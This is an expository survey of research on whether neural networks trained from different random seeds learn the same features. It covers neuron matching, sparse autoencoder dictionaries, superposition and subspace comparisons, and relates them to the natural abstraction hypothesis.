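# Variability of learned features across random seeds and training runs

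## What can differ between two training runs, and why it matters for natural abstractions

Neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights usually end up about equally good at their task. To find out whether they also end up alike inside, researchers train the same network several times and compare what each copy has learned. The answer bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the broader claim that a wide range of learners in the same environment come to use largely the same high-level abstractions of it.

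The seed is a number that determines all the random choices in a training run. It sets the starting weights. In some set-ups it also sets the order of the training examples, so a new seed changes both. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, compared networks that differed in both. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the starting weights and gave every run the same data in the same order.

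Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained an image classifier on the ImageNet photo collection four times, each from a different random starting point. The four networks classified 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent of the test images correctly. Networks can have such similar accuracy without having learned the same features. Two networks that are each right on 58.7 percent of the images could both be right on as few as 17.4 percent of them. Even two networks that gave the same answer to every image might rely on different features, such as the shape of a dog's ears in one and the texture of its fur in the other. Li and colleagues therefore asked whether such networks learn radically different features that perform alike, or largely the same ones.

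### Neurons, directions and subspaces

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A layer with 4,096 neurons produces 4,096 numbers, so it represents each input as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Each neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of that space. A convolutional layer applies the same small detectors at every position of an image, and its units are these detectors, called channels. The first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues has 96 channels.

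Nothing obliges a network to give each property of the input its own coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work with the idea that networks represent features as directions, which may run along a neuron's axis or at any angle to it. Their standard illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words: the vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", lands near the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. In a representation of this kind, the activation vector x is a weighted sum,

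x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is the strength with which that feature is present in the input. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from feature strengths to activations, is linear.

The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions and lean towards one in which a feature is any property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. That definition is awkward for studying seeds, because it assumes that features recur across runs, which is what such a study has to measure. Here, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether with one neuron, one direction or several directions together.

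Several directions together span a subspace, which is the set of all points that some weighted sum of them can reach. Two directions that don't lie along the same line span a plane, and so do countless other pairs in that plane. Any such choice of directions is a basis for the subspace. Much of the disagreement between training runs comes from the difference between a subspace and its basis, since two runs can use the same plane with different basis directions.

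### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as requiring both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can still recover the value of every feature to within a stated error.

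Their smallest planar case shows how that can work. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the cosine between any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, reading along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the exact answer. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions without error, provided only one is present at a time. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder could tell that input from an empty one.

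Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues tested this in toy networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. They cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But if large models do something similar, most of their neurons will respond to mixtures of features, and researchers will need a method other than inspecting single neurons to find the directions that correspond to individual features.

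### What a sparse autoencoder does

The usual means is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and the decoder turns z back into an estimate x̂ of the original:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

E and D are matrices of learned weights, e and d are learned offsets, and σ is a function that makes the entries of z non-negative and mostly zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space. A dictionary feature is one column together with the rule for when its entry of z is active, and the dictionary is the set of all these features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form in which training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus, in some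 versions, a penalty that controls sparsity.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty, which adds up the feature strengths:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (z₁‖D₁‖ + z₂‖D₂‖ + …)

Here ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of column i, and λ sets how heavily activity is penalized. Without the length factor, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long. They used this method to fit dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

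The L1 penalty also pulls all feature strengths towards zero, including those that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaces it with TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone, and the experimenter chooses the number of active features directly.

Neither version guarantees that there is one best dictionary. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physical equations, states that infinitely many oversized dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. Special assumptions about the data can rule some of them out. Still, Shi and colleagues are right to separate the claim that one can read a feature's value from the claim that one has found its true direction, and to require separate evidence for the second.

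### Differences that do not count

Some differences between two networks don't affect what they compute, and a fair comparison has to remove them first. The simplest is the order of neurons within a layer. Swapping two neurons, along with the weights that lead out of them, leaves every output of the network unchanged. The first layer of Li and colleagues' networks has 96 channels, which can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁰ different orders without changing the function, and the seed in effect picks one. Neuron 12 in one run therefore has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose make the same point about SAEs: shuffling the entries of a dictionary gives weights that look quite different but do the same thing.

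To deal with this, researchers compute the similarity between every unit of one run and every unit of the other, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. A looser alternative matches each unit to its most similar counterpart, even if several units end up with the same one.

Two runs can also differ in the scale of their neurons. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number leaves the result unchanged. Li and colleagues compared neurons by the correlation of their activations over many images, which does not depend on scale. SAE training usually fixes the scale by holding every decoder column to length 1.

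Rotation takes more care, because it is harmless in some layers and ruinous in others. Brown and colleagues start from a network with two layers and no nonlinearity, which computes W₂W₁x. Rotate the first layer's output by any rotation matrix O, and let the second layer undo it:

W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x

The function is the same for every O, so an individual neuron in the middle could represent almost anything. A rotation can also make neurons that each respond to one feature respond to several. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features lie along two neuron axes, and a 45-degree rotation makes both neurons respond to both features, though the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

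A nonlinearity such as a ReLU removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Brown and colleagues tested how much the axes matter. They took a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images with 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation to its first layer just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer, and retrained everything after it. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network. The retrained layers could not undo the rotations, and error rose about as much as it did when the frozen layers had untrained, random weights.

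The right allowance therefore depends on which part of the network is being compared. Layers that apply a nonlinearity have axes worth comparing one by one, though Brown and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds do not end up with the same axes. The residual stream of a transformer, the running sum that successive layers read from and add to, has no such axes in principle, although there is some evidence of special coordinates in practice. A study that compared residual streams coordinate by coordinate could report disagreement between two models that compute exactly the same thing.

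### Retraining the model and retraining the autoencoder

Discussions of seed dependence often conflate two experiments that answer different questions. In one, researchers retrain the model, as Li and colleagues did with their four classifiers. After they account for order, scale and harmless rotations, any remaining difference is in what the models learned.

In the other, researchers keep one finished model and retrain only the SAE. Paulo and Belrose did this with several language models. For Meta's Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The model's weights and activations were the same in every run, so differences between the SAEs cannot by themselves show that two models diverge. They do undermine the hope that an SAE lists the features a model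 "really" uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary of features is one useful way among others to divide up activation space.

One can also train a fresh SAE on each of several freshly trained models, but this mixes the two sources of variation. If the features of two such SAEs disagree, the models may differ, or the SAEs may have divided the same representations into features differently. The comparison therefore needs a baseline for how well two SAEs trained on the same model agree. Decoder directions from two models also lie in different activation spaces, so the cosine similarity between them isn't meaningful until the spaces are aligned. Researchers often avoid this problem by running the models on the same inputs and comparing when the features are active.

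*PhysSAE* varies the seed of the solver network and the seed of the SAE separately. For each equation and each solver seed, it trains three SAEs with different seeds and matches their directions. It reports that individual directions are not stable across SAE seeds, but that its measure of where causal effects are located in the dictionary is stable across solver seeds. A design that varied only one kind of seed could not have separated these two findings.

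A shared seed can make learned features look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. If two of those SAEs agree, part of the agreement may come from their shared starting weights.

### Levels of description

Whether two training runs agree depends on what is compared. Studies in this field compare runs at five levels.

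| Level | What counts as agreement | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Each unit has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs | Order and scale of units |
| Dictionary feature | Each learned direction of one SAE reappears in another | Order of the dictionary |
| Subspace | Two sets of directions span the same region | Choice of directions within the region |
| Whole layer | Two layers arrange the inputs in the same geometry, or one can stand in for the other | Rotation and overall scale, or whatever a small connecting layer can correct |
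| Algorithm | Two networks reach the answer by the same steps | Which neurons and directions carry out the steps |

If the neurons of two layers match exactly, one for one, then their subspaces and overall geometry also match, but the reverse does not follow. Dictionary features are harder to place in this ordering of stricter and weaker matches, because even two identical layers can yield different dictionaries.

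A small case makes the gap between levels concrete. Take the three directions from before, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and suppose that one SAE has learned them. A second SAE has learned the same three turned by 60 degrees, so that its directions lie at 60, 180 and 300. The cosines between the two sets are:

| | 60° | 180° | 300° |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| **120°** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
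| **240°** | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each direction in the first set has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest neighbour in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues count two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose use the same cut-off. By that rule none of the three features reappears, and no other pairing would change this, because no cosine in the table exceeds 0.5. Yet the two SAEs agree completely on the subspace, because both sets of features span the same plane. For instance, the direction at 60 degrees is the sum of those at 0 and 120.

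The example uses a turn of 60 degrees, which is the worst case. After a turn of 30 degrees, the nearest cosines would be 0.87 and all three features would count as shared. A random turn fails the test about a quarter of the time. The 60-degree turn also makes the second set the exact opposite of the first, so *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which ignores the sign of the cosine, would score this pair as a perfect match. Keeping the sign seems better here, since feature strengths are never negative and an arrow can only push one way. Agreement on the plane is informative only if the two runs could have found different planes. A layer with two neurons has only one plane, whereas in a layer with several hundred, two random planes would barely overlap.

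The meaning of the mismatch depends on the data. If the activations are spread evenly around the circle, both dictionaries do equally well by symmetry, and only the seed determines which one is learned. But if each input contains just one feature, at 0, 120 or 240 degrees, the first dictionary describes every input with one active direction while the second needs two, so the second SAE has missed the real features. Gerasimov and colleagues make the same distinction for SAEs on real models, where a feature may fail to reappear either because its direction is absent from the new dictionary or because the new dictionary describes the same region in another basis. A low match rate doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

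### Why repeated runs test the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. For example, predicting how a box of gas will push on a piston requires the gas's energy, volume and number of particles, but not the exact path of each molecule. The hypothesis also holds that many different kinds of learner will find roughly these summaries and use them as concepts, and that human concepts are largely of this sort. One mathematical version uses natural latents, which are variables that can be inferred from any of several separate parts of a system. The hypothesis matters for AI because it would be much easier to specify what we want from a machine if its concepts matched ours.

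Two runs of the same training recipe are about the easiest test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The networks share an architecture, data and an objective, and differ only in a few random numbers. If even they learned different abstractions, it would be hard to expect agreement between a neural network and a human brain, which share far less. Agreement between the runs would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis than disagreement would be against it, because the networks might agree only because their shared design gives them a bias that other kinds of learners lack.

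The level of description also matters, because the hypothesis is about concepts rather than neurons. Suppose two networks track the energy of the gas, one with a single neuron and the other with a pattern spread over forty. A neuron-by-neuron comparison could find almost nothing in common, even though both networks have the same abstraction.

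## Matching single neurons between trained networks

The strictest way to compare two trained networks is to take a neuron in one and look for a neuron in the other that responds to the same inputs. Li and colleagues did this with their four ImageNet classifiers. Each follows the design of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers.

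### Pairing units by correlation

Li and colleagues ran the networks on the whole ImageNet validation set and recorded the activation of every unit, at every image position in the convolutional layers. For each layer, they computed the correlation between every unit of one network, Net1, and every unit of another, Net2. For conv1, this gives a 96 by 96 table of correlations.

They chose partners from these tables both by one-to-one matching and by a looser method, which they call semi-matching, that lets several units share a partner. Suppose Net1 has units a and b, and Net2 has units c and d. Unit a correlates with c at 0.9 and with d at 0.3, while unit b correlates with c at 0.8 and with d at 0.1. Semi-matching pairs both a and b with c, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching must also use d, and the pairing with the highest total is a with d and b with c, which lowers the average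 to 0.55. Unit a is then matched to a unit it correlates with only weakly, even though Net2 contains a close match for it.

In conv1, the two methods paired most units with the same partner, especially the best-matched ones. The semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Li and colleagues then counted the Net1 units that had no counterpart in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5.

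| Layer | Units | Share with no counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

At conv4, only about 30 of Net1's 384 units had a counterpart. In one passage, Li and colleagues describe conv5 as one of the two best-matched layers by average correlation, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.

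Correlation detects only linear relationships, so it could have missed pairs of units that depend on each other nonlinearly. To check this, Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's, whether or not the relationship is linear. The results were much the same, and seven of the eight best pairs in conv1 did not change.

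One reason a unit can lack a counterpart may be that the two networks use different numbers of units to represent the same subspace. Li and colleagues suggested this explanation for cases where one-to-one matching did much worse than semi-matching. For example, Net1 might have six filters for human faces and Net2 five. Five of Net1's filters would find a partner, and the sixth would be matched with an almost unrelated filter, even though both networks represent faces.

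This can't explain the units that also matched poorly in the semi-matching, where units could share a partner. Li and colleagues took these to be rare features that one network learns and another does not. But a low correlation shows only that no single neuron in Net2 responds similarly, and several neurons together might still represent the same feature. Li and colleagues found this for some of the units in the first two layers, which they could predict from small groups of units in the other network.

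### Universal neurons in language models

A cut-off of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a layer has thousands of units, any neuron will correlate somewhat with its best match in the other network, even if the two networks' axes are independent. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline correlation in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*.

They used replications of OpenAI's GPT-2 in two sizes, small and medium, with five seeds of each. The neurons they compared are in the model's feed-forward layers (MLPs), which alternate with its attention layers and apply a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The medium model has 98,304 such neurons. Over 100 million tokens of text, Gurnee and colleagues computed the correlation of every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four and kept the highest value for each model. For the baseline, they multiplied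 the activations of each layer in the other models by a random matrix, which roughly amounts to rotating the axes, and searched for the best match again. The excess correlation of a neuron is the difference, averaged over the other models m:

excess = average over m of (best correlation with a neuron of m − best correlation with a rotated axis of m)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3 percent) met this threshold, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, an open language model, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. They suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't fully explain the differences because Pythia-160M is not much larger than GPT-2 small.

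A neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in each of the four. The gap between its best and worst match across the models averaged only 0.049, or 0.105 among the universal neurons. The closest match also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

Most universal neurons are inactive on most inputs and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The activations of non-universal neurons are closer to a bell curve. When Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons by what activates them, the largest group responded to a single word or piece of a word, mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responds to the letter and to words beginning with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, or grammatical features such as negation and plurals.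 Some respond to topics, including one for places in Canada and another for places in Japan.

Neurons late in the network are easier to describe by their effect on the output. One raises the probability that the next token is a year between 1700 and 2050, and another lowers the probability of an opening parenthesis. Neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common after the midpoint of the network, but neurons that suppress a group outnumber them in the final layers. All five seeds of GPT-2 medium show this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues also studied weights instead of activations, and found neurons that change the confidence of the whole prediction while hardly changing the order of the candidate tokens, and neurons that can in effect switch off an attention head.

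Many universal neurons have near duplicates within their own model. GPT-2 medium, for example, has 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the start of a text. These duplicates lend some support to the six-filters-against-five explanation. Gurnee and colleagues' score lets neurons share a partner, so extra copies don't lower it, but a one-to-one matching would leave some copies without a partner whenever two models had different numbers of them. Few of the duplicates have the same weights, however, so they may respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones.

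Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked at how these neurons develop. They examined five seeds of GPT-2 small at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens of text. The share of universal neurons rose slowly:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
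| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most of the universal neurons were already present at the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so it is unclear when in that quarter they appeared. The share of neurons counted as universal depends much more on the threshold than on the stage of training. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share almost fivefold. More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. This figure exceeded 90 percent in the last two layers and was lowest in layers 2 to 5.

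Nandan and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on the universal neurons by setting their outputs to zero. This raised the loss and shifted the predicted probabilities substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed very little. This is hard to believe, because those neurons are about 94 percent of the total, and zeroing them would shut down most of every feed-forward layer, which should noticeably harm GPT-2's performance. The effect of removing the universal neurons is more plausible, especially in the first layer, where many of them probably identify the current word. But the experiment doesn't establish that the other 94 percent are unimportant.

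### Wider networks do not agree better

In theory, the randomness in a layer's starting weights averages out as the layer gets wider, and none is left at infinite width. Two infinitely wide networks trained the same way should therefore have the same neurons, apart from their order. Brown and colleagues asked whether neurons begin to match at widths that people can train.

They measured agreement with permutation-correlation:

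perm-corr = max over p of [Cov(X₁, Y_p(1)) + Cov(X₂, Y_p(2)) + … + Cov(Xₙ, Y_p(n))]

Here Xᵢ is the activation of unit i in one network, Yⱼ is the activation of unit j in the other, Cov is their covariance, and p is a reordering of the n units. The formula gives the score of the best one-to-one matching. A score near 1 would mean that the two layers are the same up to the order of their neurons. Brown and colleagues averaged the score over all layers.

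In pairs of trained ResNet-20 networks, which are small image classifiers, permutation-correlation stayed almost constant and well below 1 as width increased from the standard size to 32 times that. If neurons do converge as networks grow, they must do so at far greater widths.

More surprisingly, two untrained networks with random weights had a higher permutation-correlation than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest. By this measure, training made the neurons less alike. A plausible reason, which Brown and colleagues did not test, is that random filters respond mostly to coarse properties of an image, such as brightness, so each is easy to match with a similar filter in the other network. Training makes units more selective, and may do so differently in each network.

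### Why two networks can be averaged anyway

These results seem to conflict with a well-known line of work on linear mode connectivity. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the lists of all the weights in two trained networks, one can form networks in between by mixing them:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, for α between 0 and 1

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two originals. The barrier is how much loss or error rises along this path, and two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is essentially zero.

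Mixing the weights of two networks trained from different seeds usually works badly, partly because their neurons come in different orders. Researchers therefore reorder one network's neurons first. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, describes matching neurons either by how close their activations are or by how similar their weights are. Earlier studies found that after such reordering, the error barrier between wide CIFAR-10 networks dropped below 2 percentage points. For ImageNet networks, the barrier also shrank with width but remained large. These results do not establish that wide networks contain the same neurons in a different order, though they may suggest it.

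Brown and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow. In their ResNet-20s, the barrier fell as width grew, but permutation-correlation did not rise. When they mixed the networks without reordering the neurons, the barrier still fell with width. An earlier study missed this because, after mixing the networks, it did not recompute the statistics used to normalize activations. Finally, they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights had the same overall size. The resulting loss in accuracy also shrank as the networks got wider.

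A random network has learned nothing, so shared neurons can't explain that last result. Wide networks tolerate a lot of noise in their weights, so averaging one with a second network does little damage even if the two are unrelated. Successful averaging therefore makes the neurons of two networks appear to match better than they do.

### The axes matter, but many sets of axes work

Even if trained networks don't share a set of neurons, their individual neurons are not arbitrary, and some axes work better than others. Brown and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which the retrained layers could not undo a random rotation. Rotating and freezing just one layer also raised the error significantly, and the increase was larger for deeper layers. The first few layers were relatively resistant, which fits earlier findings that the early layers of an image network can be random without much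 loss in performance.

The basis of a layer therefore matters, but many bases are good. Training finds one of them, and the seed determines which. Randomly rotating a good basis almost never produces another good one. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, this means that failing to match neurons between two networks is weak evidence that they learned different concepts.

Brown and colleagues also found a simple way to make neurons match more closely across runs. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks significantly raised permutation-correlation, both in ConvNeXt models (a modern convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 and in vision transformers on ImageNet. Swapping layers directly between the two models then reduced accuracy less.

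They had suspected that the residual stream caused the effect, because it carries the early coordinates forward to later layers. But when they made this path completely linear in a ResNet-20, the effect was about the same as in the ordinary version. The cause is still unknown, but much of the disagreement between later layers seems to depend on what the network learns in its first layers.

### Agreement above chance

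Other researchers have compared networks of the same kind and concluded that their neurons do converge. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, began with a weakness of semi-matching, which makes a wide enough network look similar to almost any other. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three completely different ones, and network Z has copies of all six. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, so X and Y each get a semi-matching score of 1 with Z, although they have nothing in common with each other.

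Their alternative, soft matching, works for networks of different sizes. It gives each of the Nₓ units in one network a weight of 1/Nₓ and distributes that weight over the other network so that each of its N_y units receives 1/N_y. The score is the average correlation between matched units, weighted by these amounts, under the distribution that maximizes it. In the example, half the weight from X goes to the copies of its units in Z, and the rest has to go to units that don't resemble them, so the score is 0.5. When the networks are the same size, soft matching reduces to ordinary one-to-one matching.

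Khosla and Williams used this score to test whether networks trained from different seeds arrive at similar neurons (the convergent basis hypothesis) or at similar subspaces with arbitrarily rotated axes (the arbitrary basis hypothesis). They compared two trained networks while gradually rotating the axes of one, from no rotation to a completely random one. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. It would have stayed the same if the two networks' axes had no special relation to each other. The score also fell when the networks had different architectures (ResNet-20 and VGG-16) or were trained on different image collections (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Khosla and Williams concluded that the networks had found "similar (though obviously not identical) bases". They suggest that this happens because of nonlinearities, which give the neuron axes their special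 status. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) goes further and derives a near-exact match of neurons for sufficiently hard tasks, provided that two adjacent layers already agree up to a linear map.

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the rotation test on larger networks trained on ImageNet. For every convolutional layer, they found the best one-to-one matching between two seeds, first with the original axes and then after a random rotation of one network. They used cross-validation, fitting the matching on some images and scoring it on others. This keeps pairs that agree only by accident from inflating the score, which is a risk when searching thousands of possible pairs. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across layers.

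| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes | Advantage of original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the last column as a drop in alignment. A positive score can't drop by 202 percent, so the column must show how much higher the original axes score than the rotated ones, as a percentage of the rotated score. They interpret the results as strong one-to-one correspondence between neurons. The original axes score higher in every network, but the rotated scores are high too. In at least one layer of ResNet-50, the original axes score only 3 percent higher than random ones. Much of the raw correlation between matched units therefore doesn't depend on the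 particular axes that each network learned.

These findings are mostly compatible with those of Brown and colleagues, because the two groups used different baselines. Khosla and Williams compared a trained network's axes with rotated versions of them, which tests whether neurons from two runs line up better than arbitrary directions would. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, which tests whether training makes neurons more similar across runs. Both groups used ResNet-20, and both results could be true of the same pair of networks. Suppose that matched units correlate at 0.5 in two untrained networks, at 0.4 in two trained ones, and at 0.3 after the axes of one trained network are rotated. The trained neurons would then line up better than arbitrary directions but less well than untrained neurons.

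An average above chance does not imply that most neurons have counterparts, because a minority of good pairs is enough to raise it. Li and colleagues found near-perfect pairs and very poor ones in the same layer. Language models are a clear example. Gurnee and colleagues also used a rotated baseline and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons beat it by a wide margin.

One conflict remains, over whether trained networks are more aligned than untrained ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that they are on all their measures, including one-to-one matching, while Brown and colleagues found the opposite at nearly every width. Both groups compared trained with untrained networks, so the choice of baseline can't explain the conflict. However, they used different architectures and different measurements, with Kapoor and colleagues using only the activation at the central position of each channel.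 Kapoor and colleagues got similar results on CIFAR-100, so the scale of ImageNet is probably not the reason. Applying their procedure to the ResNet-20s of Brown and colleagues would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or the scoring method.

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked when agreement appears. Nearly all of it was present after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), when accuracy was still far from its final level. They infer that it comes mainly from image statistics and the architecture's biases, and only slightly from the finished solution to the task. If they are right, the neurons that two runs share are limited evidence for natural abstractions, because a learner with a different architecture would lack those biases.

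## Comparing subspaces and whole layers

Li and colleagues looked for matching groups of neurons as well as matching pairs, to test whether their networks shared subspaces even where individual neurons did not match.

### Predicting one neuron from a few others

Li and colleagues trained a linear map W from a layer of Net1 to the same layer of Net2, with an L1 penalty on its weights, a method known as LASSO:

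loss = average of ‖y − Wx‖² + λ · (sum of all |Wᵢⱼ|)

Here x holds the activations of Net1 and y those of Net2 for the same image. The penalty drives most weights to zero, which makes the prediction inaccurate if a neuron in Net2 depends on a mixture of many Net1 neurons. If the neuron depends on only a few, λ can increase a lot before the error increases. The table gives the prediction error for several values of λ.

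| Layer | No penalty | λ = 10⁻⁴ | λ = 10⁻³ | λ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 |
| conv2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 |
| conv3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 |
| conv4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
| conv5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

In conv1 and conv2, the error hardly changes as the penalty λ rises to 10⁻³, by which point most of the weights are zero. At that penalty, the conv2 map uses an average of 2.5 units to predict each unit. With a slightly stronger penalty, the conv1 map uses an average of 4.7, with an error of 0.235.

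Under the heaviest penalties, these errors level off near 0.5, which is therefore roughly the error of a map that predicts nothing. Relative to that error, the conv1 map leaves about 47 percent of the variance unexplained, and the conv2 map about 78 percent. The figure of 2.5 units for conv2 is less impressive than it sounds because a map that predicts little needs few inputs.

For conv3 to conv5, the map had high error even without a penalty. Li and colleagues did not know whether the representations differ or the training had failed to find a good map. The table gives some reason to suspect the training. Any penalized map is also available without the penalty, so the unpenalized map should fit at least as well, yet in every layer some penalized map had a lower error. The high errors in the deeper layers are therefore weak evidence that the representations differ.

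Li and colleagues also grouped the conv1 units of both networks by the strength of the weights between them. Most of the smallest groups contained one unit from each network. Some larger groups contained four units from each network, and the two sets of four appeared to span the same four-dimensional subspace. They concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular basis vectors.

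The evidence for this is fairly good in conv1, weak in conv2 and absent in higher layers. It also comes from a map fitted in only one direction, from Net1 to Net2. Predicting Net2's units from Net1's shows that Net1 contains much of the same information, but the subspaces coincide only if Net2's units also predict Net1's.

### Matching subspaces in both directions

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, required a match to hold in both directions. They ran two networks on the same inputs and recorded each neuron's responses as a list of numbers, one per input. The lists for a group of neurons span a subspace. Since the next layer receives only weighted sums of the neurons' responses, two groups with the same span can pass on the same information.

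A set X of neurons in one network and a set Y in the other form an ε-approximate match if

dist(z_x, span of Y) ≤ ε‖z_x‖ for every x in X

dist(z_y, span of X) ≤ ε‖z_y‖ for every y in Y

where dist is the distance from a neuron's list to the nearest point of the span. At ε = 0, each group must reproduce the other exactly. At ε = 0.5, the part of a neuron's response that the other group fails to reproduce may be up to half as long as the whole response.

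The union of two matches is always a match, because adding neurons to a group cannot shrink its span. So there is one largest match, which contains all the others. Wang and colleagues call it the maximum match and measure overall similarity by the share of neurons it contains.

A simple match is one that cannot be built by combining smaller matches. If many simple matches paired one neuron with one neuron, the networks would agree neuron by neuron. If all the simple matches are large, the networks agree only at the level of groups of neurons. In an example from Wang and colleagues, neurons x₁ and y₁ both have the responses (1, 0), while x₂ has (0, 1) and y₂ has (1, 1). x₁ and y₁ match on their own. x₂ and y₂ do not, but {x₁, x₂} matches {y₁, y₂} because each pair spans the whole plane. Both matches are simple, although the second contains the first.

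To find the maximum match, Wang and colleagues prune the two layers:

1. Start with all the neurons in both layers.
2. Remove each neuron of the first network that is too far from the span of the second network's remaining neurons.
3. Do the same for the second network.
4. Repeat until a full round removes nothing.

This never removes a neuron that belongs to the maximum match, because if a group of neurons cannot reproduce a response, no subset of that group can either.

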